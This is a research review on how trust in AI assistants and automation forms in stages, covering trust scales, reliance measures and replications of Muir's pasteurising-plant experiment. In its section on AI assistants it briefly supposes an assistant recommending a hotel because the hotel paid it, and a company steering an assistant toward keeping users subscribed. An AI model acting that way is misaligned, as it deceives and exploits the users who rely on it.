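# How user trust in AI assistants forms in stages and resists disconfirming evidence

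## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean, and how are they measured?

Researchers in psychology, organisational studies and human-computer interaction study trust in AI assistants, which are conversational programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, draft text, give advice and sometimes serve as company. These assistants make mistakes, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones, so users repeatedly have to decide how much to accept without checking. Researchers want to know how this willingness to accept answers forms and why it sometimes doesn't decline after a mistake. They also ask whether the basis of trust changes as people get used to an assistant, since theories of human relationships describe trust as based first on weighing what one could lose, then on knowing the other person's record, and finally on identifying with them.

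A user might ask an assistant whether two medicines are safe together, get a wrong answer, and a week later still rate the assistant as highly as before and consult it every day. Her trust may have resisted the evidence, but she may also never have learned that the answer was wrong, and her daily use may have little to do with trust. Distinguishing these possibilities requires clear terms and some knowledge of what the usual measurements capture.

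### What trust rests on

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a user who asks an AI assistant about medicines is far more vulnerable than one who asks for a limerick.

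Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgements about the other party, plus the truster's general inclination to trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be bad with customers. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Their example is an employee considering a possible mentor. The mentor may know the company very well and have a spotless reputation, but the employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake, because a mentor with no particular attachment to her might use the confession to benefit the company at her expense. A devoted mentor with no political sense could damage her career just as badly.

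Philosophers dispute whether this model applies to software. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report the standard objection that genuine trust needs a partner capable of goodwill or commitment. On this view, a program has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. They reply that people may treat a program as something to trust even if the philosophers are right. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), had earlier adapted the three grounds to machines as performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), so that any good intentions belong to the designers.

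Cognitive trust rests on judged competence and reliability, while affective trust rests on an emotional bond. A user who has checked fifty of an assistant's answers and a user who finds talking to it comforting might both rate their trust at 6 out of 7, but for different reasons. Affective trust also differs from a belief in benevolence, since a user can conclude that an adviser means well without feeling attached to it. A wrong date is direct evidence against an assistant's competence, but at best an indirect reason to feel less attached to it. Affective trust might therefore hold up better after errors, but whether it does is an empirical question.

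### Reliance, continued use and calibration

Reliance is acting on an assistant's output, whether or not the user trusts it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. They often don't; for example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it.

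People can also rely on advice from someone they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues point out that outside controls or a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without any trust.

People's attitudes to AI only partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, leaving about 82% of the variation in how often they did so unexplained. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted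 their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

Continued use is even cruder, because a log of visits measures neither trust nor reliance. Someone who opens an assistant every day for a year but checks every line of its output may rely on it less than someone who consults it twice a year and accepts everything.

Calibration is how closely a user's trust in an assistant, or reliance on it, matches the assistant's reliability. A user over-relies by accepting a wrong output and under-relies by rejecting a correct one. Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

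They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user who trusts a 60%-accurate assistant almost as much as a 90%-accurate one has poor resolution, even if her trust happens to suit one of the two. Specificity is how closely trust tracks an assistant's particular functions, or changes in the assistant over time. A user with low specificity would trust an assistant's arithmetic because she trusts its spelling.

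Researchers have not agreed on one definition of calibration. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes two early studies from the same year, one that defined calibration by users' reliance and another that defined it by their trust. Trust and reliance can differ because a user may know exactly how bad a tool is and still have to follow it.

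### Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000, for automation in general. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust, which they treated as opposite ends of a single scale.

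Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust belong on a single scale. They had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The single scale fitted the answers poorly, but a model that treated trust and distrust as separate factors fitted them acceptably.

This matters when studying errors. Suppose that after the assistant makes a mistake, a user's average on the trust items stays at 5 out of 7 while her average on the distrust items rises from 2 to 4. From the same answers, a researcher who reverses the distrust items and averages all twelve will report that trust fell from 5.4 to 4.6, while one who looks only at the trust items will report no change.

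Scharowski and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the validated questionnaires they borrow, and few then check that the new version still measures the same thing. Many researchers write their own items or ask a single question, which makes results hard to compare. Scales also mix different grounds for trust. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used one includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A factual error could reasonably lower a user's rating on the first item but not the second, and the average of the two would then show a small drop that matches neither.

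### Measuring reliance from behaviour

In most behavioural studies, the user answers a question alone, sees the assistant's answer, and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the assistant's answer. The experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used it alongside the agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the assistant's. The agreement rate is the weaker measure because a user who would have given the same answers anyway scores 100% without relying on the assistant.

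For numerical questions there is a finer measure, weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A user guesses that a parcel will cost £40 to send. The assistant's figure is £60, and the user settles on £55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way. A value of 0 means that she kept her own figure and 1 that she adopted the assistant's. (When the two figures coincide from the start, the formula divides by zero and yields nothing.)

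Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people typically move their estimates only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, although averaging their estimate with that of one randomly chosen adviser would generally make them more accurate. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people.

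A person with a weight of 0 may still have used the advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people who kept their initial estimate could still use advice close to it as confirmation, and became more confident. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) instead treats a weight of 0 as a sign that the person ignored the advice completely.

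Neither the switch rate nor weight of advice reflects who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two rates, both restricted to cases of initial disagreement. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched when the assistant was right and the user was initially wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their answer when they were right and the assistant was wrong. The invented counts below show why both rates are necessary. They cover two users who each answer true-or-false questions and initially disagree with the assistant 60 times.

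| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, user wrong (40 cases): switched | 30 | 36 |
| Assistant wrong, user right (20 cases): switched | 12 | 6 |
| Switch rate, all 60 cases | 70% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 30/40 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |

The two users switch equally often, but User B is much better at picking the right moments.

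Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Without explanations of the advice, participants switched to correct advice in 29.6% of cases and kept their answer against wrong advice in 71.9%. They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave in to correct advice. These similar rates are better explained by participants mostly keeping their first answer, whether or not it was right, than by the researchers' interpretation that participants could recognise wrong advice.

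A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. They switched to correct advice in 38.9% of cases, more often than the first group, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. They held firm about as often as the first group, and their average trust rating was nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 compared with 4.45.

Reporting only one of the two rates can make a mixed result look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched correctly more often when explanations included examples than when they didn't, but held firm less often than people given no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

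Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step procedure may itself reduce over-reliance by anchoring people to the answer they first gave alone. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no first answer to defend, so laboratory studies may well overstate how often everyday users resist wrong advice.

### Four explanations of unchanged trust

The user with the medicines has not changed her rating or her daily use, and at least four different things could explain this.

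A user whose trust rating stays steady after the assistant makes an error may not have noticed the error. In that case she has seen no disconfirming evidence, and we would expect her rating to stay the same. Researchers can check by asking users which answers were wrong or, better, by showing a randomly chosen half of them the correct answers. If trust falls only in that half, the other users had missed the errors.

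The user may also have noticed the error and reasonably given it little weight. If 190 of the 200 answers she had checked before were right, one more mistake lowers the assistant's record from 95.0% to 94.5%, a change too small to show on a seven-point scale. To test this explanation, researchers would need her own history with the assistant and her estimates of its accuracy before and after the error. A user who weighs evidence sensibly should also respond when errors accumulate or when a particular kind of error has high stakes.

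She may instead have excused it. The worrying kind of error discounting is giving an error less weight than the same error would get from a less trusted source. But a trusted source often has a better record, which justifies some leniency. To separate the two, an experimenter has to hold the record and the error constant and vary only the user's closeness to the assistant. If closer users still mark the assistant down less, the record cannot be the reason. Asking people why they forgave the error is of limited help, because a common excuse such as "I phrased the question badly" is sometimes true.

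The remaining possibility is that her use never depended on trust. Her employer may pay only for this assistant, or it may be quicker than the alternatives. This would explain why her use didn't change but not why her trust rating didn't, though use and trust are easy to confuse when researchers measure trust by counting visits. Steady use alongside a low trust rating or frequent checking of the output would support this explanation. A stronger test is to offer another assistant that is equally convenient, since people who stayed for lack of alternatives should then switch.

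More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person, and certainly of the same sample. To separate them, a study has to record over time which errors each user noticed, how accurate she thought the assistant was, how she rated her trust in it, and how she handled the answers that followed. Tracking these over time is the requirement that existing studies meet least often. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that most scored each interaction separately, with little attention to how reliance develops.

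## What stages does trust pass through between people?

Psychologists who study couples and management researchers who study business partners have proposed similar stages of trust. In both accounts, trust rests first on something fairly easy to check and later on what the other party wants. If trust does change in kind as a relationship matures, the same lapse should do more damage at some points than at others.

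### Predictability, dependability and faith

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, divide trust in a partner into three parts. Predictability is confidence about specific behaviour, based on the partner's consistency so far. For example, someone whose partner has phoned on every trip expects him to phone on this one. Dependability is confidence in the partner's character, especially his honesty and reliability when there is something to lose. Faith is confidence that he will go on caring in circumstances the couple has never faced. Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, explain that the model needs faith because past behaviour can never establish how someone will act in an unknown future, so at some point a person has to go beyond the evidence.

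The object of trust gets more abstract at each stage, moving from what the partner does, to what he is like, to why he does it. This affects what counts as disconfirming evidence. A missed phone call directly contradicts the prediction that he will call, but it is weak evidence about his character and weaker still about whether he cares. For one dependability item in Rempel and colleagues' questionnaire, respondents report whether they believe their partner even when his excuses sound unlikely. Those who agree get a higher trust score, so some readiness to excuse a partner is part of trust as the questionnaire measures it.

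The original evidence for the sequence is thin. *Trust in close relationships* reports a survey of established couples whose answers fitted three distinct components, with faith the most closely tied to love and happiness. But a single survey can't show which component came first. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, looks back on the study as "seriously under-powered" and its results as preliminary. (Muir nevertheless adapted the three components to machines.)

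Later experiments examined how trust affects the way people interpret a partner's behaviour. Holmes and Rempel had 82 established couples discuss a difficult issue in their relationship. Beforehand, a third of the couples recalled a time when their partner had responded to their needs, a third recalled a time when their partner had disappointed them, and the rest, the control group, only thought about the issue. Each person then watched a recording of the discussion and rated the moments that had affected them. High-trust couples gave the most positive ratings overall, and they reacted most positively after recalling a disappointment. Medium-trust couples who had recalled something good rated their partner's behaviour more favourably than the control group did, but rated their partner's motives less favourably.

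Recalling a disappointment raised high-trust people's ratings, which were already higher than other people's. High-trust people may have had nicer partners, but that would explain only the original difference and not the increase, since the researchers decided who recalled what. In a separate two-year study, Miller and Rempel found that changes in trust depended less on how partners behaved in a conflict than on the motives people saw behind the behaviour. People who credited a partner with good motives, even after what they considered bad behaviour, tended to trust more two years later.

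Rempel thinks high trust can break. People can minimise or reinterpret a single lapse, but repeated lapses become hard to explain away, and once people begin to doubt, they may reinterpret the earlier ones too. A dramatic act such as infidelity can destroy trust at once. On this account, trust that resists single errors may still respond to evidence, but late and suddenly.

### From penalties to shared aims

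*Business on a handshake* (Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin, 1992) discusses business partners, who have more reason than couples to begin by protecting themselves. The first form of trust it describes is deterrence-based, which exists when losing the relationship or suffering retaliation would harm the other party more than cheating would benefit it. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) interprets this as trust that starts "below zero", because the main concern is to avoid being hurt.

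Deterrence gets stronger when the parties deal with each other repeatedly or in several ways at once, because each then has more to lose. It also gets stronger when cheating would damage a party's reputation with others in the same trade, which Shapiro and colleagues call reputation as hostage. Knowledge-based trust comes from regular communication and a kind of courtship, in which each party learns how the other behaves and whether they suit each other. Identification-based trust develops when one party takes on the other's preferences as its own. Joint products, shared goals, a common name and working in the same place encourage this.

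Shapiro and colleagues were unclear whether these are stages or just three things trust can rest on. Lewicki and Bunker (1996), in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, made them stages and renamed the first one calculus-based trust, because people weigh the benefits of a relationship as well as the penalties for breaking it.

In their model, a relationship moves from calculus-based to knowledge-based trust when the two parties see each other in many different circumstances. This can happen slowly, as when a parent greets the same child-care worker every morning, or within hours, as when two strangers get stuck in a lift. Contact has to be varied as well as frequent, since a hundred identical transactions show only how someone handles that transaction. The parties also start to pay less attention to differences that might make the other a threat, and more to what they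 have in common.

The move from knowledge-based trust to identification-based trust is rarer. The two people have to use what they know about each other to find common aims, and develop strong feelings for each other. Either can then act on the other's behalf, because each is confident the other will protect their interests.

Most relationships never reach this stage, and many stop at calculus-based trust. Lewicki and colleagues list four reasons. The parties may not need anything more, as when a customer just wants clean clothes at a fair price from a dry cleaner. Rules may already govern the relationship so tightly that there is little left to trust, as with a stockbroker. The parties may have learned enough about each other to know that the relationship won't go further, or one of them may have broken the other's trust. Only the last of these is a failure, so a user who stays at the first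 stage with an assistant for three years because she needs nothing more hasn't failed to develop trust.

### One missed deadline at each stage

Suppose Ben promises Ana some sales figures by Friday and sends them on Monday, after the meeting she needed them for. The stages imply that Ana's response will depend on which stage of trust she and Ben have reached, because the delay bears on something different at each one.

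At the calculus stage, Ana counted on Ben because he stood to lose something by being late, perhaps her future business. He was late anyway, so the penalty was too small or he doubted that she would impose it. She has little other reason to trust him, so her trust should fall sharply. It might recover if she added a late fee. In *Trust dynamics and repair*, a 2017 interview, Lewicki told Gillespie that he and Bunker used to picture trust as a game of Chutes and Ladders, in which players climb step by step and can slide back down in one move. They found that the picture didn't suit long-term relationships.

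At the knowledge stage, the effect depends on what Ana expected. If Ben met his last 40 deadlines and she knows that his computer failed on Friday, one delay should barely change her forecast. If he is always three days late, she will have asked for the figures early, and the delay will only confirm what she knew. Lewicki and Bunker argue that even this kind of predictability increases trust, as with a friend who says seven o'clock and reliably turns up at half past. Surprises, especially repeated ones, are what should damage trust.

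That argument stretches the word "trust". Ana's forecast of Ben's lateness is well calibrated, but she isn't willing to make herself vulnerable to him in the expectation that he will act well. Lewicki and Bunker themselves adopt a definition of trust as confident positive expectations about someone's motives, and they cite the view that it is more than predictability. Similarly, a user who knows that an assistant always gets citations wrong has useful knowledge of it but doesn't trust its citations.

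At the identification stage, Ana believes that Ben wants the project to succeed as much as she does. Monday's delivery matters to her only as evidence of whether he does. If he was up all night with a sick child, her trust may not fall. But if he held the figures back so that a rival could present first, that one delay could end the relationship, whatever his record. Lewicki describes betrayal under high trust as traumatic because the victim is both surprised and humiliated at having been so naive.

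So the staged models predict that once trust rests on shared aims, ordinary mistakes should matter less and signs of disloyalty should matter more. Few studies have tested this directly. In *Plain Sailing or Choppy Water*, Kelly, van der Werff and Freeney (2025) criticize researchers for concentrating on how trust forms and how people repair it after a violation, while saying little about ambiguous threats in between. A late file with no explanation is one example of such a threat.

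### Do the stages hold up?

Questionnaire evidence supports some differences between forms of trust but not the full sequence. In 1998, Lewicki and Stevenson wrote questionnaire items for calculus-based, knowledge-based and identification-based trust. Each respondent answered them about two of four people: a colleague they worked well with, the person they trusted most, someone who had seriously violated their trust, and a professional contact. The answers fitted three related types. As the model predicts, identification-based trust was highest for the most trusted person and calculus-based trust for the professional contact, but the results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent.

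This shows that close and distant relationships involve different kinds of trust, but not that one kind turns into another, because nobody followed a relationship as it moved from one kind to the next.

McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi ran three follow-up studies, which Lewicki and colleagues summarise. The researchers dropped the calculus-based items because they mostly measured fear of penalties and didn't form a consistent measure across different types of relationship. That left knowledge-based and identification-based trust, plus a separate affective form. In the third study, which followed relationships over time, trust developed and the three remaining forms predicted different outcomes. This is the best evidence here that the forms are distinct, but without a working measure of the first stage, the study couldn't show trust moving beyond that stage.

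Lewicki, who co-authored the three-stage model, no longer considers the middle stage, knowledge-based trust, a form of trust. He told Gillespie that it had always been the hardest component to measure, and that he and his colleagues had come to see knowledge as a feature of the relationship that drives trust. He still defends the other two stages, although one failed as a measure and he thinks both need better definitions.

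Lewicki also no longer thinks that one form replaces another. Two strangers who share a nationality or profession may immediately have some identification-based trust, while a long marriage keeps some transactional elements. He trusts his wife to look after their children but not to clean his study, because she might throw out an unfinished research paper.

*Perceived trustworthiness of knowledge sources* (Levin, Whitener and Cross, 2006) provides more direct evidence that the basis of trust varies with the age of a relationship. Among people who sought knowledge from colleagues, seeing a colleague as trustworthy was associated with demographic similarity in new relationships, with the colleague's trustworthy behaviour in intermediate ones, and with a shared perspective in old ones. The last two fit the move from knowledge to identification quite well.

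The cue in new relationships, being of the same gender or age, fits less well. It gives neither person a way to punish the other, so it looks more like the instant identification that Lewicki describes than like a calculation. The comparison was also between different relationships, and colleagues who see things the same way may be more likely to keep working together. Shared perspective could be a reason some relationships last, as well as something that develops in them.

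A looser model fits these results better. Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and Camerer (1998) described two overlapping forms of trust, calculus-based and relational. Relational trust covers both emotional attachment and identification. They added institution-based trust, which rests on supports such as legal protections and helps the other two develop. As people interact repeatedly, the relational share grows and the calculative share shrinks, but neither has to disappear. This model has no sharp transitions between stages, and it makes weaker predictions about how one error should affect trust, since any reaction could reflect a mixture of calculative and relational trust.

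### Strangers who trust each other at once

Strangers often trust each other a lot, even though all of these models imply that trust should be modest at first. Lewicki and colleagues describe a survey in which MBA students with no shared history reported remarkably high trust in each other, and an experiment in which participants risked money on strangers with little sign that they would get anything back. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998) offered a three-part explanation: some people are inclined to trust anyone, institutions protect people from being cheated, and quick impressions fill in for missing knowledge, for example when someone puts a stranger in a trustworthy category.

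Members of temporary teams, such as airline cockpit crews and surgical teams, have to depend on each other within minutes of meeting. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996) called the result "swift trust" and traced it largely to roles. A co-pilot can count on a captain she has never met because they share training, procedures and professional standards.

Campbell and Camanto compared 387 people in romantic relationships of under six months with 460 people in relationships of over five years. Trust was as high in the new relationships as in the old ones and, if anything, slightly higher. This was true of overall trust and of predictability, dependability and faith separately, even though people who have been together for a few months have had very little chance to see how consistently their partner behaves.

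The comparison didn't follow anyone over time, so it didn't measure growth in trust directly. Couples who distrust each other tend to split up, so selection alone should have given the five-year group higher scores. This makes the lack of a difference stronger evidence against the staged model. However, ratings near the top of the scale leave little room for growth, and a questionnaire with high scores that were harder to reach might have found a difference.

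One defence of a staged account is that high initial trust can still be calculus-based. A passenger who trusts an unknown pilot may be relying on licences, inspections and the pilot's wish to stay alive. This argument accounts for the institutional part of McKnight's explanation and much of swift trust, but not for trust based on a first impression.

A second reply is that early trust is as strong as later trust but has different content. Holmes described trust in new couples as a naive expression of hope, which becomes an assessment of the partner only when the two start to depend on each other and notice what they could lose. If so, the parts of trust should fit together differently in new and long-term relationships. Camanto (2023), in *The Concept of Trust in Newly-formed versus Long-term Romantic Relationships*, suggested that the two groups might construct the concept differently, but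 the later chapter reports the same overall structure in both groups and describes the small differences between them as not meaningful.

Campbell and Camanto's third reply is what they call depth of trust. They think a rating of 6 out of 7 measures how comfortable someone is with their current vulnerability, not how vulnerable they are. A woman who lets a new boyfriend hold her spare key and a woman who shares a mortgage and two children with her husband may both answer 6, but the second has far more at stake. This is plausible, and it matches the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. But they haven't settled on a way to measure depth, so for now the idea explains the flat ratings without making any prediction that could prove it wrong.

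These replies defend the idea that the basis or depth of trust changes, but only by giving up the idea that trust ratings should rise. Unchanged ratings on a trust questionnaire then can't count as evidence for or against a staged account. Researchers would have to find out what people's trust is based on and what they are willing to risk on it.

### What could each stage mean with an AI assistant?

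Calculus-based trust between people depends partly on penalties. A user can cancel her subscription, leave a bad rating, complain publicly or perhaps sue, but these penalties all fall on the company that runs the assistant. One cancellation costs the company very little, but many users together can hold its reputation hostage.

Penalties also deter only what someone can choose to do. The prospect of losing a client may stop an accountant from padding a bill, but it can't make an AI assistant know the right dose of a medicine. At best, penalties give the company a reason to test the assistant more carefully. The user can still calculate how much time a correct answer saves, how much harm a wrong one could do, and how easily she can check it. For many purposes she never needs more than this, as with the dry cleaner.

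Knowledge-based trust needs a party that stays recognisably the same. People change, but a colleague who was careful with figures on Friday is rarely careless with them on Monday. A company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and keep the name and the interface. Suppose a user has found 190 of an assistant's 200 answers correct. If she counts the whole record, one more error barely changes her estimate of its accuracy. But if the model has changed and she gives each old answer a tenth of the weight of a new one, her record shrinks to the equivalent of 19 correct answers out of 20, and the same error lowers her estimate from 95% to 90.5%. How much the old record should count depends on how similar the two models are, which she usually can't see. She may not even know that the model has changed.

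The record also has to be varied. In Lewicki and Bunker's account, colleagues get to know each other by seeing how each responds in different situations. Someone who uses an assistant only to polish emails has learned almost nothing about how it handles tax law.

Identification is the hardest stage to apply to AI assistants. Lewicki and Bunker describe it as mutual, with each party understanding the other well enough to act on the other's behalf. A user can feel that an assistant is on her side, and she may be partly right, since a company can train an assistant to pursue its users' goals. But the company also decides how far the assistant pursues them, and it has its own aims, such as keeping her subscribed. She might identify with the assistant's apparent character, the company's stated values, or a group of fellow users, and these could diverge.

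Users also lack the usual evidence that an assistant shares their aims. Lewicki and colleagues describe research on couples in which people came to trust a partner more after seeing that partner accommodate them or make sacrifices for them. These acts are informative because the partner gives something up. An assistant gives up nothing when it agrees with a user or stays patient late at night, and it can talk about shared goals in its first reply. The relationship can therefore seem to have reached the last stage of trust before the user has any record by which to judge the assistant.

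If users do come to identify with an assistant, the staged models predict that they will easily forgive it for getting a date wrong. They should react much more strongly if they learn that it recommended a hotel because the hotel paid it to, even if they enjoyed their stay.

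## Does trust in machines form in the same order?

In the late 1980s, Bonnie Muir applied Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's model of trust in couples to industrial automation. She predicted that operators' trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the same order as a couple's, from predictability through dependability to faith. Her experiment showed the reverse order, and two later attempts to repeat it produced neither order. Researchers still use the sequence to interpret trust in AI assistants, although one interview study of chatbot users rejects it.

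### The prediction and the pasteurising plant

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir redefined the three components of trust for machines. Predictability is how consistent a machine's actions seem in a given situation. Dependability is how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole, rather than on one of its parts. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its behaviour so far gives no evidence about.

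These definitions allow faith to come first, because faith goes beyond the evidence. The predicted order still seems natural, since operators have to watch a machine for a while before they can tell how consistent it is.

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) tested the prediction with a simulated milk-pasteurising plant. In the version that Lee later rebuilt from the published description, a pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the start. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty. They always control the heating by hand, but they can type in the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller.

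The pump could respond inaccurately to the rate requested, or its display could show the wrong rate. Each kind of error could be absent, constant or variable, which made nine versions of the plant. Lee set the constant error at 10%, so an operator who asked for 20 litres a second might get 22, or might get 20 while the display showed 22.

After each run, operators rated the pump by marking 100-millimetre lines. They rated its predictability by how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment, its dependability by how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and their faith in it by how well they expected it to cope with other states of the system in future. They also rated their overall trust in the pump.

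The researchers then used regression to find which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at each point. Faith would be the best predictor if operators who gave high faith ratings also gave high trust ratings, and the other two ratings were only weakly related to trust. This method depends on differences between operators, not on how high the ratings are. If every operator rated predictability at 95 out of 100, that rating would predict nothing, even if predictability was the reason they all trusted the pump.

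Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir and Moray report that the level of trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. Steady ratings could hide a change in what trust is based on, as with the new and long-term couples.

They also found that operators' trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, which gave them fewer chances to discover that it had gone wrong.

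### Two attempts to repeat the result

For the first replication, Lee recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The analysis covered nine of them, because three let the vat run empty. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every point, alone accounting for 86 to 92% of the variation. Faith accounted for 69% after the first training session but only 26% after the last. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* in an online atlas of replications lists the published version of Lee's study (Lee et al., 2021) as a failed replication.

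The second replication used twelve engineering undergraduates, because the original operators had been engineering students. Lee could analyse ten of them. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at the start, but by the end of training faith was the best, with a Bayes factor of 50, compared with 45 for predictability and 8 for dependability. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one statistical model over another. When the students then ran a version of the plant without faults, dependability was the best predictor again.

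| | Original study | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor, first training session | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Best predictor, last training session | Dependability | Dependability | Faith |
| Best predictor, plant without faults | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Time on the automatic pump | 12% | 64% | 27% |

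Lee thinks the results differ mainly because automation became commonplace between the late 1980s and 2018. Students in the first replication used the automatic pump heavily, which fits this explanation. But they also said the plant was hard to run and that they expected the automatic mode to score better, so they may have used it because they doubted themselves. The engineering students used it much less, and dependability still came first for them.

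Another difference is that the original operators could earn a bonus. Lee also had to guess some settings, and used a pump rate of 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80. This may have made the faults harder to notice. The replications give good reason to doubt that faith generally comes first, but we can't tell from them why it did in the original study.

In the first replication, students' average trust was 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it was erratic. Errors in how the pump responded had no clear effect on trust, even though students scored worst when the pump's error was constant. Trust seems to have depended more on what students saw on the screen than on how much the faults hurt their scores.

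### Why might faith come first?

One explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people reported more initial trust in automated systems than research on trust between people would predict. Hoff and Bashir attribute this early trust to faith, since new users have no record of the system's performance to go on. People's heavy reliance on language models from the first trial would fit the same explanation.

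High expectations can make errors more damaging, and Proctor cites evidence that a failure reduces trust in automation more than trust in a person. The timing of the failure also matters. In trials at Jaguar Land Rover, people took nine short trips in a slow self-driving pod. On one trip, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres away and lost power. This happened on the fifth trip for 25 people and on the first for another 25.

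Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. It recovered immediately in people who had already had four good trips, and two trips later it was higher than before the incident. In the other group it took about seven trips to return to its starting level. The groups took part in separate small trials, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, one plausible explanation is that people could treat the incident as a glitch if they had already had good trips, but not if they had only their expectations.

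Trust can also come from other people. Lee and See describe a study in which operators responded more slowly to warnings when false alarms were common, but gossip that understated how common they were counteracted this effect. Labels can have a similar effect. In another study they cite, people thought a television set presented as a news specialist provided better content than a general-purpose one.

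Lee and See also note that Muir and Moray's operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of faith. The description can't fully explain the order, because Lee's students had a detailed manual and their trust still tracked dependability first.

Some evidence from real workplaces fits Muir's original prediction better. Lee and See describe Zuboff's field study, in which workers' trust in new technology depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. Lee cites research that found predictability important to professional rail operators' trust in real automation. People who are held responsible for accidents may have more reason than students running a simulated dairy to test a machine before trusting it.

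Lee and See suggest treating the three components as kinds of information, which they call performance, process and purpose, rather than as stages. People can learn about any one of these first and use it to guess at the others. For example, someone who hears that a hospital commissioned an assistant for its doctors may infer that its medical answers are accurate, while someone who tests it on twenty questions and sees it get them right may infer that its makers took care. On this view, the order in which trust forms depends on what people learn first.

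Lee's driving experiment, in which 56 people read either a detailed or a general description of a partly automated car before driving it in a simulator, allows a limited test of this view. After people had read the description but before they drove, all three components predicted trust in the detailed group, while only dependability and faith did in the general group. Faith generally remained a predictor in the general group throughout the drives. This suggests that faith matters more when people know less, although dependability was generally the strongest predictor in both groups.

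### What can't these experiments show?

The three ratings overlapped heavily. After the first training session of Lee's first replication, dependability accounted for 92% of the variation in trust and predictability for 83%. The two were so closely related that the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects. When Lee left dependability out, predictability and faith together accounted for 84%. The wording of the dependability question also inflated its figure, because asking whether you can count on the pump to do its job is almost the same as asking whether you trust it.

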